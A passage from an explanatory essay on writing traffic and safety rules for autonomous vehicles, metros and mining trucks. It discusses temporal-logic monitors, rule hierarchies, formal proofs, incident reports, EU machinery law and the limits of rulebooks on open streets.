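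- SafeDistance holds if the gap is larger than a formula much like the RSS one, but without the term for acceleration.

The part "CutIn ∧ P ¬CutIn" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other vehicle is cutting in but wasn't a moment before. The whole formula therefore means that, at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the gap must be safe.

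This makes the rule definite but also narrower. The formula replaces the law's "generally" with a single three-second exception. A driver who takes four seconds to drop back gently behind a merging lorry breaks the formula, though a German court might well excuse the delay.

Monitoring is fairly simple once the formula exists. At each time step, the software works out whether the conditions are true for every vehicle within sensor range, and a monitor reports whether the formula holds. Because the monitoring program could contain a mistake, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues wrote German traffic rules in a theorem prover, replaced vague terms such as "safe distance" with exact ones in verified steps, and had the prover generate the monitoring code (*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, 2017).

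A monitor only detects a breach. To enforce a rule, the car can start a fixed response, as RSS requires, or it can test a manoeuvre against the formula before carrying it out and reject any that would break it. SanDRA takes the second approach with driving software in which a language model makes the decisions. A separate verification step applies the traffic rules as formulas, because the model might interpret them ambiguously if they were put in its instructions instead.

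### How often people break the formalised rules

The Munich group tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Only 37% of the vehicles obeyed every rule tested. 63% kept a safe distance throughout, and 78% kept to the speed limits. Nearly all obeyed the rules against needless braking (95%), overtaking on the right (99%) and obstructing the flow of traffic (over 99%). No vehicle broke the rules on reversing, stopping or leaving an emergency lane, but those situations never arose in the recordings.

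The test was lenient, which makes the distance figure more surprising. It assumed that the following car would react in 0.3 seconds and could brake at 10 m/s², about as hard as a good car can brake on dry tarmac. For two cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is then only about 7 metres, compared with 36 under the German rule of thumb and 40 in the RSS example. But the gap grows quickly when the follower is faster. A car at 126 km/h closing on a lorry at 80 km/h needs about 48 metres, so drivers who come up close before changing lanes may account for many of the breaches.

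Junctions are harder to formalise, and mistakes there cause more accidents. According to official German figures for 2019, priority errors caused 17.6% of car accidents, and errors in turning, reversing and moving off another 18.9%. Following too closely caused 16.1%. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) translates the German rules for stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns. Its stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds in front of the line. In recordings from two real junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied, but this overstates how well drivers obeyed the rule, because most of them never had to pass a stop sign. Those who broke it usually rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just beyond it.

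The results probably show both that people often break the law and that the formulas are stricter than the law as courts and police apply it. A manufacturer still has to choose between a car that copies ordinary drivers and breaks the written rules, and one that follows the formulas exactly and drives differently from most of the traffic around it. The cars that rolled through American stop signs behaved much like the German drivers, and were recalled for it.

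The junction rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view. They don't cover the crash in May 2026, both because an officer was directing the Waymo car and because a truck hid the officer.

### From one rule to a whole code

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) translated the UK Highway Code into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They went through all 307 rules by hand and left out those that make no sense for an automated car, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility. They turned the rest into 313 short Prolog rules, often writing several for a single rule in the Code.

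For example, rule 226 says that drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, may also use fog lights, and must switch the fog lights off when visibility improves. It became two Prolog rules. One returns "must: headlights on" and "should: fog lights on" under the condition "visibility seriously reduced", and the other returns "must: fog lights off" under "visibility clear". The labels follow a distinction in the Code, where "must" has the force of law and "should" doesn't. Translation can also shift a rule's meaning, as it did here by turning "may" into "should".

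The car sends this program its beliefs about the road and its intentions, and receives a list of actions. The program doesn't need access to the manufacturer's source code, so an outside body could use it as a kind of driving test. However, the car still has to determine whether visibility is seriously reduced. The Code gives 100 metres as a guide, but somebody has to build a system that can judge that distance in fog. Collenette and colleagues also assume that the car reports its beliefs honestly, and they cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, as a reason not to take this for granted.

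The Code implies an order of authority in which police officers override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent signs, and permanent signs override everyday rules. The program doesn't include this order or check whether the actions it returns conflict, so the car has to resolve any conflicts itself.

### A car parked beside a solid line

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example of such a conflict from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a lane beside such a line, an automated car may be unable to follow both unless the lane is unusually wide.

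Suppose the parked car takes up 1.8 metres of a 4.2-metre lane and its owner will be away for ten minutes. The automated car is 2 metres wide, so passing with a full metre between them needs 4.8 metres. The automated car can wait, squeeze past with a gap of 0.4 metres, or cross the line by 0.6 metres to keep the full metre.

| Manoeuvre | Shortfall in the one-metre gap | Distance over the line | Time spent blocking the lane |
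|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |

Each manoeuvre breaks exactly one rule, so logic alone isn't enough to choose between them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed choosing with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a numerical measure of how badly a manoeuvre would break it. A manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

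Each manoeuvre breaks only one rule, so the car chooses the one that breaks the lowest-ranked rule. If the rule against blocking the lane ranks last, the car waits. If the rule against crossing the line ranks last, it crosses the line. If the one-metre gap ranks last, it squeezes past. A ban on collisions would rank above all three, so the car wouldn't cross the line in front of an oncoming bus under any of these orders.

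A strict order like this can give silly results because no amount of a lower-ranked harm ever outweighs a higher-ranked one. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against blocking the lane, the car would block the lane for ten hours rather than put a wheel over the line. A developer could add a higher-ranked rule against blocking a lane for more than, say, 30 seconds, but someone would have to choose that limit. Censi and colleagues also allow two rules to have no order between them, which better reflects disagreement about their importance, but the car may then need some other way to choose.

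### Who decides when safety beats the law

Engineers are now asking regulators to accept this sort of ranking openly. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a report on a panel at the 2026 World Congress of SAE, an engineering society for the vehicle industry, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write that in safe driving, safety "can, and often must, override strict legal compliance". Their examples include crossing a double yellow line to get around a hazard and briefly exceeding a very low speed limit in a parking area to avoid becoming an obstruction. They want regulators to require a transparent hierarchy of principles showing how and when a car makes such trade-offs, instead of enforcing each rule rigidly.

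The examples are persuasive, but someone must choose and defend the ranking. Crossing the line puts oncoming drivers at some risk. Squeezing past shifts the risk to anyone who opens the parked car's door, and waiting shifts it to people further back, who may include a patient in an ambulance. A manufacturer choosing the ranking has a commercial interest in shorter journeys and could describe a time-saving habit as a safety measure. A regulator would have to work out in advance which rules will conflict, so it would be writing rules again. A mistaken ranking would affect every car in the fleet until the company corrected it.

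Even without a written ranking, a car that comes up behind the parked vehicle will do something, so its software already favours some rules over others, whether or not anyone outside the company can find out which. A published ranking at least gives regulators and courts something to criticise. California's safety exception to traffic law permits such choices without requiring the company to publish its priorities. However, the panel's proposal is expert opinion, and Li and colleagues offer no evidence that regulators could judge a ranking well.

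### Rules with "unless" clauses

Another way to handle conflicts is to write the exceptions into each rule. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to capture, have the form "if A then do X, unless B, in which case do Y". For the parked car, the rule might be "if a parked vehicle blocks the lane then wait, unless it has not moved for 30 seconds and the oncoming lane is clear, in which case cross the line slowly". A lawyer or a road safety campaigner could understand a rule written this way and object to it.

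De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a system that enforces such rules while a machine is running (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). They tried it on a humanoid robot for a rehabilitation centre, where the robot guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals under nine main and subsidiary rules. The enforcer is a separate program wrapped around the robot's ordinary software. It monitors sensor data, determines which rules apply and sends the required action to the component that schedules the robot's tasks, which gives that action priority over the tasks already planned. Staff can add, change or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the software.

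The order of the clauses affects what the robot does. In one rule, if the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless one of these conditions applies:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks through its screen what they want.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

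Later clauses override earlier ones, but in the team's translation into code a clause applies only if all the conditions before it are true. A patient who finishes every repetition and then feels unwell doesn't meet the first condition, so under this rule alone the robot would show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues intended this sequence so that the robot would not interrupt sessions needlessly, and they say its basic programming should deal with severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the rule in English could easily expect the robot to do something else.

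Before the robot runs, the team checks the rules for inconsistencies and contradictory orders, such as opening and closing the same door. They also record which principles each clause favours and which it sacrifices. For instance, they record refusing food outside mealtimes as protecting the patient from harm but sacrificing some dignity and autonomy. Keeping this record is close to the public defence of priorities that the SAE panel wants from carmakers.

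In tests in simulation and on a real robot, the enforcer kept the robot to its rules and added negligible running time. This is encouraging, but delays are more dangerous in driving. The robot has to reach a stable point in its current task before it can safely switch to another, and a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in half a second. The method also requires people to anticipate the relevant exceptions, which is harder for a public road than for a clinic.

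### Translating the law with language models

This work takes a lot of expert time, and each country has its own traffic law, so researchers have turned to language models to do the translation. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), these models are now the most common way to turn ordinary language into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural networks on shared tests. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses them to convert traffic rules into Prolog in stages. Zin and colleagues carried out a similar project in 2025.

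A translation can be wrong in its grammar or in its meaning. Software can detect a formula that breaks the grammar of the logic, or stop a model from producing one. Errors of meaning are much harder to catch. For example, a model translating the distance rule might leave out "P ¬CutIn". The result would still be a valid formula, but the three seconds would start when a cut-in ended instead of when it began. If a lorry took four seconds to change lanes, the car behind could stay too close for seven seconds instead of three, and the monitor would report no breach.

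*LTLGuard* (2026), which works with small language models, scores grammar and meaning separately. Scores for meaning tended to improve most when the system forced the output to be grammatical and gave the model relevant earlier translations as examples. One test requirement was written in such broken English that nobody could tell what it meant, and every version of the system got it wrong.

Accuracy has to be very high before anyone can rely on the output unchecked. If a translator got 95% of rules right, a rule set the size of the Highway Code program would still contain about 16 wrong ones, all unmarked. Somebody therefore has to check every rule, and the people who know the law usually can't read the logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to help such readers by prompting the model to explain which words of the requirement produced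 which part of the formula. It also discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. The timeline may be the better safeguard because the tool draws it from the formula itself, whereas a model that has misread a rule may give a convincing explanation of the wrong formula.

Lawmakers did not specify the three-second allowance after a cut-in or the assumed braking rates in section 4(1) of the StVO, so better translation of the rule won't supply them. Choosing these numbers means deciding what the law should require. If a language model generates them, a person with the authority to make that decision needs to approve them.

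## Why rules work on railways, in mines and on mapped routes

Rules work well on driverless metros largely for two reasons. First, one operator runs all the trains and can measure their brakes, so engineers can determine how hard the train ahead may brake and how quickly the train behind reacts before service begins. German traffic law doesn't specify either value for cars. Second, engineers can keep almost everything except trains off the track.

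### How a driverless metro keeps trains apart

The signalling system has four jobs:

1. **Describing the track.** Older systems divide the line into fixed sections called blocks. Newer ones measure it continuously and record where every station, slope and set of points lies.
2. **Finding the trains.** In a typical block system, a weak current runs through the rails of each block, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which marks the block as occupied. In newer systems, each train counts its wheel turns, corrects the count as it passes transponders at surveyed places, and reports its position by radio.
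3. **Giving permission to move.** A trackside computer gives each train a limit that it must not pass, and moves the limit forward only over track that it has established is clear.
4. **Enforcing the limit.** A computer on the train compares its speed with the distance left and applies the emergency brake if the train is about to run out of room.

In simplified form, the train has to start braking before the distance to its limit falls below

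d = vρ + v² / (2b)

where v is its speed, ρ is the delay before the brakes take hold, and b is the braking rate that engineers can rely on. For a train at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) with a delay of 2 seconds and a braking rate of 1 m/s², d is about 290 metres. Real systems also allow for slopes, for acceleration during the delay and for errors in the measured position.

This is close to the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, but it does not subtract the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. Metro engineers generally assume that the train in front could be standing still at its last reported position. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected that assumption for cars because traffic could not flow with it. It works for metros because even on a busy line trains run about 90 seconds apart, and a train at 80 km/h covers 2 kilometres in that time.

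The system also treats missing information as danger. A broken wire interrupts the current just as a train would, so the block shows as occupied. If a train loses its radio link, the limit on how far it may travel stops moving forward and the train halts.

Railway rules don't need to list everything that could go wrong, because a train may enter only track known to be clear. An unforeseen fault will often leave it uncertain whether some stretch of track is clear, and the train will stop. This works only if the equipment doesn't report blocked track as clear. A shopping trolley between the rails, for example, might not short-circuit the current used to detect trains, so the operator has to keep trolleys off the track by other means.

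### Paris Metro line 14 and the B method

A simplified railway shows how engineers can prove that such rules keep trains apart. Let P(t) be the set of blocks that train t is standing on, and R(t) the set that the system has reserved for it. The safety condition is

P(t) ⊆ R(t) for every train t

R(t) ∩ R(u) = ∅ for any two different trains t and u

The first line means that a train stands only on its own reserved blocks, and the second that no two trains hold the same block. Together they rule out two trains in one block. The system allows only three kinds of action:

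- It can reserve a block for a train if no other train holds that block.
- It can release a block if the train has left it.
- A train can move onto blocks that it already holds.

Each action the rules allow preserves the condition that no reservations overlap and every train is inside its own. Reserving a free block creates no overlap, releasing an empty block leaves no train outside its reservation, and a train that moves within its reservation stays inside it. So if the condition is true when service starts, it stays true whatever order the trains run in, whereas testing could try only some of those orders.

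The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method, which extends this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Engineers begin with an abstract model of the data, the conditions that must always hold and the permitted actions. They then rewrite the model in stages until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code. At each stage, a software tool generates statements for them to prove, for example that an action preserves the required conditions or that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows.

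Line 14, the first driverless line of the Paris Metro, opened in October 1998. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) described its use of the formal method B. The B model ran to over 110,000 lines, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020). *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (Abrial, 2007) put the number of proofs at 27,800. The proof tool completed about 92% of them automatically. People guided it through the other 2,250 or so, which took about seven person-months.

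*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that after the proofs were complete, nobody found a bug in the software during testing or in service. This is an impressive record over two decades, but the claim comes from engineers at the company that maintains the main B tool. It also covers only the proved software, and broken doors or power cuts can still disrupt a line.

Some of the proof work still depends on people. For a later program of over 300,000 lines of Ada, engineers had to help with 17% of 23,000 proofs. They also added 3,000 mathematical rules to the tool and had to prove 15% of them by hand. A false rule could have let the tool accept a faulty program.

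The proofs also leave out parts of the system. According to the Paris operator's slides on the website of the B tool, Atelier B (2001), the method applies only to sequential code that nothing interrupts, and it excludes real-time behaviour and the basic software underneath. Engineers therefore have to check by other means that a correct braking command reaches the brakes in time.

Track data need a separate check too. When Siemens built the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, it proved the control software with B, but the proof relied on assumptions about the layout of the line. If the data had shown a set of points leading to the wrong track, the software could have reserved the wrong blocks while meeting every proved condition. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, reports that the B tool ran out of memory on about 80 of the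 properties Siemens needed to check, and that they solved the problem with another tool, ProB.

Much of a proved system can be reused in another city once engineers have checked the local data, and the rule about reserved track does not have to be adapted to local driving habits. Leuschel (2024) reports in *Programming in B* that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, including Paris line 4, and that about 100 metro lines use a system from its competitor Alstom that also relies on B.

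### Altering the environment until the rules fit

These proofs do not rule out a child climbing onto the track. The signalling detects trains, but it may not detect a person between stations. A metro driver would have a chance of seeing the child and braking.

*Railway applications* (IEC, 2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission standard better known as IEC 62267, sets safety requirements to make up for the absence of a driver. It applies to trains on an "exclusive guideway", a track reserved for them. Its safeguards for the track include barriers, intrusion alarms and obstacle detectors. At stations, it also covers the hazards of closing doors, the gap between train and platform, the space between coupled cars, and electrocution after a fall. IEC (2011) separately published the general hazard analysis behind the standard, for operators to use in analysing their own systems.

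The list can be fairly complete because there are a limited number of ways to reach a fenced track. Line 14 has platform doors, so passengers can normally reach only a stationary train. Nuremberg's U3 line, driverless since 2008, has open platforms with sensors that stop trains if somebody falls onto the track. The sensors don't need to distinguish a passenger from a suitcase, because the train should stop for either.

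Trespassers can still get past a fence, and detectors may miss them. But the operator can treat an intrusion as an emergency and stop the trains, which would be impractical on a city street, where people cross all day.

Level crossings are harder because road users have a right to be there. Signalling engineers can treat a crossing rather like a block. At some crossings in Britain and Germany, barriers come down and radar checks that the road is clear before an approaching train gets permission to proceed. For a few minutes the crossing becomes part of the mapped track. A lorry can still crash through the barrier after the train gets permission, perhaps too late for the train to stop.

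In 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto began running driverless iron-ore trains on its private network of about 1,700 kilometres in Western Australia. The network is not fully fenced and has public level crossings, so the company accepted some risk of people getting onto the track. It upgraded the crossings and fitted them with cameras. Elsewhere, few people are likely to wander onto the track because the trains cross mostly empty country.

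On busier main lines, an automated train needs sensors to replace the driver's eyesight. In the Sensors4Rail project in Hamburg, Deutsche Bahn and its partners fitted a suburban train with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 2021 they showed how the train could recognise objects near the track and locate itself on a digital map.

Obstacles are hard to detect in time because trains need so much distance to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs more than 1.2 kilometres, which is often further than a driver can see. A detector that performs as well as a driver could therefore still fail to prevent many collisions. It also has to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, because stopping trains for every bag would soon bring a main line to a standstill. Once outsiders can get onto the railway, its rules depend on recognising objects,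 much as a robotaxi's do.

### Driverless trucks in surface mines

Surface mines are less tightly enclosed than metros but have become a large market for driverless vehicles. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, some of which may still have drivers. A year earlier, China had 2,090, up from 562 in 2024, and Australia had 1,024, according to GlobalData figures in Mining Technology. Autonomous machines still made up only about 4.2% of the mining trucks, surface drills and loaders covered by another GlobalData estimate in Mining Technology.

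Driverless mine trucks follow rules much like those on a metro. Mine staff survey the roads and enter them in a control system, which assigns each truck a path. The operator controls who enters the autonomous area, and vehicles with drivers carry equipment that reports their positions. The system puts a "safety bubble" around each of these vehicles that driverless trucks must stay out of. The trucks also have sensors to detect obstacles, and they stop if they lose communication.

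These arrangements have sometimes failed in Western Australia. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver. A controller had told the truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way. The truck detected it but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The driver had minor injuries. A screen in the cart could show the truck's path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going.

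A near miss reported in May 2021 had a more complicated cause. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff thought the trucks had lost communication and sent two operators to drive them away by hand. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact, and the system was keeping the trucks out of the safety bubble around those vehicles.

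Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the control system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. The trucks had not detected the people about to board. DMIRS also found that staff could override functions intended as critical safety controls.

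In both cases the control system's record differed from what people on the ground believed. The water cart driver didn't know about an intersection that the system had already put into use, and the two operators thought the trucks couldn't move. A rule that relies on a shared record is only as safe as the procedures for changing the record and telling people about the changes. DMIRS therefore told mines to define the states in which a person can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

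Weather can also make the record wrong. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine after the weather changed suddenly and nobody applied a speed restriction. Fully Loaded, an Australian trucking magazine, reported this collision and a slow-speed one at a Fortescue mine the same year. A system can enforce a lower speed limit on a wet road only after someone or something has detected that the road is wet.

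These incidents caused no deaths, but a handful of reports can't show whether driverless trucks are safer than driven ones. That would require comparing their accident rates per hour or kilometre under similar conditions. Driven vehicles have a poor safety record. Hazards involving vehicles caused 16 of the 67 deaths in Western Australian mining between 2000 and 2017, according to Resources Review. Removing drivers from haul trucks takes some people out of danger, even if the trucks crash as often as before.

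Western Australia guides mines on autonomous machinery through a code of practice. An inspector may refer to an approved code when ordering improvements or prohibiting an activity (WorkSafe Western Australia, 2025). This gives the guidance some legal weight while letting each mine develop procedures for its own pit.

### Keep people out, detect them, or both

European lawmakers have written a similar approach into product law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must meet at least one of two conditions:

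- It works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge.
- It has devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby if they could create a safety risk.

The risk assessment may show that a machine needs both options, so manufacturers can't pick only the cheaper one. In the Western Australian incidents, for example, the water cart driver and the two operators were authorised to be where they were, so a fence around the mine would not have protected them.

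An inspector can check a fence for gaps, but deciding whether a detector is good enough is harder because the regulation doesn't specify how far away it must detect a person or how often it may fail. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news report on robot lawnmowers, points out that the law requires neither a camera nor any other particular sensor. Manufacturers can therefore adopt better technology, but they still have to justify their choice. If current technology cannot meet every safety objective, the regulation requires the design to come as close as possible.

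Other requirements are more definite. If a machine needs remote supervision, it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is off. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and must be able to see the area directly or indirectly. A machine that learns during use must stay within its defined task and movement space. Control systems must also prevent unexpected starts, such as when the Australian trucks drove off.

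Under a July 2026 amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's own start date of January 2027.

### What a detailed map gives a robotaxi

A robotaxi company can survey a city even though it can't fence it off. Its high-definition map typically records lane edges, directions of travel, stop lines, pedestrian crossings, traffic signals, kerbs and speed limits, often with positions accurate to within about ten centimetres.

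The map also connects these objects to traffic rules. *Lanelet2* (2018), by Poggenhans, Pauls and colleagues, describes an open map format that divides roads into short sections of lane and attaches rules to them. For example, a traffic light entry connects a section to the signals that govern it and the line where cars must stop. A priority entry lists which lanes have right of way and which must yield.

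A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s². At night, its cameras may not pick out a worn white line from that distance, but the map gives the line's position, so the car can begin braking in time. The Munich researchers' formal stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still in front of the line, and with the map, that is a definite place.

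A detailed map also helps a car interpret traffic lights. At a large junction the car may see several lights, one of which applies only to traffic turning left, and the map records which light governs its lane. If a lorry hides that light, the car can still detect from the map that it has missed a signal, so it doesn't treat the junction as one without signals. A car can drive without a detailed map, but it then has to work all this out from its sensors on the spot. A detailed map can also mislead the car once the road has changed.

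The map gives a robotaxi something like a railway's track data, but it can't supply the rest of the railway's safety system:

| What the rules rely on | Metro | Mine | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Fixed track, with data that engineers check before service | Roads that staff resurvey as the pit changes | Detailed street map |
| Entry | Trains only, behind fences or other barriers | Authorised vehicles and trained staff | Open to anyone |
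| Positions of others | Track equipment or train radio | Position reports and onboard sensors | Mainly onboard sensors |
| Response to missing information | Stop | Usually stop | Slow down, stop or ask for help, depending on the place |

In the metro and the mine, the four features support one another. A fixed layout lets engineers specify exactly where a vehicle may go. Controlled entry keeps out most of the people and vehicles that can't report their positions. This leaves few kinds of actor, so the rules can cover nearly all of them. When something unexpected happens, the machine can usually stop without creating a new danger, so the rules only need to identify when it is safe to continue.

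Under the same approach, a robotaxi could drive only where people were guaranteed to stay out of its way. It could hardly move on a street with parked cars and a busy pavement, because anyone might step out. Its developers therefore have to let it rely on predictions of what people will do, and the map adds little to those predictions beyond the locations of crossings and schools.

The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, partly substitutes for the fencing that public roads lack. Under rules dating from 2018, California requires a manufacturer to describe the ODD when it applies for a deployment permit, and to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The software can enforce a geographical limit by not planning routes beyond it, and a regulator can check the car's recorded positions. Weather limits are harder to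 enforce because the car has to estimate how heavy the rain is.

A regulator can also change the area where a system is allowed to operate. If a company's cars handled freeway construction zones badly, for example, the regulator could ban the cars from freeways without writing a rule for every kind of zone. The cars would no longer encounter those zones, but journeys would be slower and more of the driving would be on city streets.

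But an operational design domain (ODD) restricts only the automated car and doesn't keep others out of its way as a railway fence does. A city could make a road more like a railway by reserving a lane for driverless buses and putting barriers along it. The rules for those buses would be much easier to write, but other road users would lose the lane.

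## Why no list of rules covers every situation

No rulebook can list everything that may appear on an open street. People give different reasons for this, some of them weaker than they look.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known argument is that the words in a rule don't settle every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. For Hart, a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Somebody has to decide the debatable cases, because logic only shows what follows once a person has decided whether the toy is a vehicle.

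Rules leave some cases unsettled, a feature Hart called their open texture in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He thought better drafting could reduce it but never remove it, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. Someone who bans vehicles from a park for the sake of peace and quiet has not yet weighed that peace against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Rules could settle every case in advance only if the world had a finite number of features, and we knew all of them and every way they could combine. A fenced metro comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, at least for keeping trains apart.

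Things a car meets on the street can fall into the penumbra of a rule's terms. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and another that dragged emergency-scene tape down the road. It may be unclear whether wet concrete counts as a road surface, or plastic tape as an obstacle. A judge can decide such a question after hearing both sides, but a car's developers have to settle it beforehand. Hart warned that freezing the meaning of a term settles future cases "in the dark". For example, the Munich researchers' formula for cutting in covers any vehicle that straddles the lane line at an angle towards the automated car. A van that has broken down across the line could meet that definition without cutting in at all.

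Hart's reply to the sceptics was that most cases are clear. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that his targets were American legal realists, who in his view exaggerated the uncertainty of law because they studied hard cases from the appeal courts. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, admitted this bias and said that litigated cases were no better a guide to normal life than homicidal mania. Videos of confused robotaxis are a skewed sample too. Cars routinely stop at red lights without any doubt about what "red" means, and a speed limit in kilometres per hour has almost no penumbra of unclear cases.

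Hart's critic Lon Fuller objected that a rule can give a bad result even when its words are clear. He asked whether the park rule would keep out a military truck, in working order, that a group of patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer prefers Fuller's other example, a ban on sleeping in a railway station that applies to a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep, so the ban clearly applies, but its purpose was to stop people from living in the station.

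A clear rule can still fail in a situation nobody anticipated. For example, a rule might require a robotaxi to wait until the officer who stopped it waves it on. If the officer gets into a patrol car and drives away without doing so, the robotaxi waits forever. More precise wording wouldn't help. Somebody would have to think of the case and add an exception.

So language is a real but limited problem for rule-writers. A park keeper can deal with hard cases as they arise if they are a small share of the total. For a machine that can kill, the important measure is the share of harm that hard cases cause, which can't be determined by analysing what words mean.

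### A billion combinations

Another argument starts from arithmetic. Suppose a developer describes a road by 15 conditions, such as light, rain, surface and traffic, and gives each condition four possible values. Light might be daylight, dusk, night with street lamps or night without. The number of combinations is

4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824

or about 1.07 billion. A simulator running one test per second would need 34 years to get through them.

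Many faults appear when just one or two conditions take particular values, regardless of the others, so testers can often test every pair of values at least once instead of every full combination. The 15 conditions form 105 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 1,680 to cover. A single test covers 105 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and in practice around 30 well-chosen ones are enough.

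A smaller case shows how this works and what it misses. With three conditions of two values each, there are eight combinations, but these four tests include every pair:

| Test | Light | Road | Camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Clean |

Suppose a car fails to detect the lane only when lights reflect off a wet road at night into a dirty lens. It passes all four tests because none of them combines night, a wet road and a dirty lens.

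Richard Kuhn and colleagues, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known failures in four kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two conditions explained between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the software, and no failure needed more than six. If driving software behaved the same way, covering every combination of values for any six of the 15 conditions would take at least 4,096 tests and probably several times that, which a simulator could easily run. But none of the four systems had to interpret a street through cameras, so the limit of six may not apply to driving software.

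Some dangerous combinations also arise inside the vehicle. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with three simple safety-related functions. One plans a path, another slows the car sharply if it strays from the path near an obstacle, and a third limits how fast the car can steer at low speed, to protect the steering system. On a tight turn at an intersection, beside a concrete barrier, the car can't steer fast enough to follow its path and drifts towards the barrier. The second function then slows the car, which tightens the steering limit further, and the car stutters in the middle of the intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of some parameters and found no basic flaw in the design.

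The billion combinations are a bigger problem for testing than for writing rules, because a single rule can cover many of them. A speed limit of 50 km/h applies in all 1.07 billion. Well-chosen tests make the listed conditions manageable, so the main difficulty is a sixteenth condition that nobody put in the table. The table also describes conditions at a single moment, so it can't represent the order of events in the Waymo crash of May 2026, where the car detected the officer before the truck hid the officer.

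### The heavy tail

Koopman and Widen say that how much danger the missing conditions could add depends on how hazards are distributed, citing Koopman's argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If a few common hazards cause most of the risk, developers will meet them during testing and fix them. If most of the risk comes from a very large number of different hazards, each extremely rare, the distribution has a heavy tail, and fixing the hazards seen so far barely lowers the total risk.

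Two hypothetical cities show the difference. In each, a car meets 20 dangerous situations per million miles, and the developer drives 5 million test miles and perfectly fixes every kind of hazard it meets.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 20 | 20,000 |
| How often each kind turns up | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
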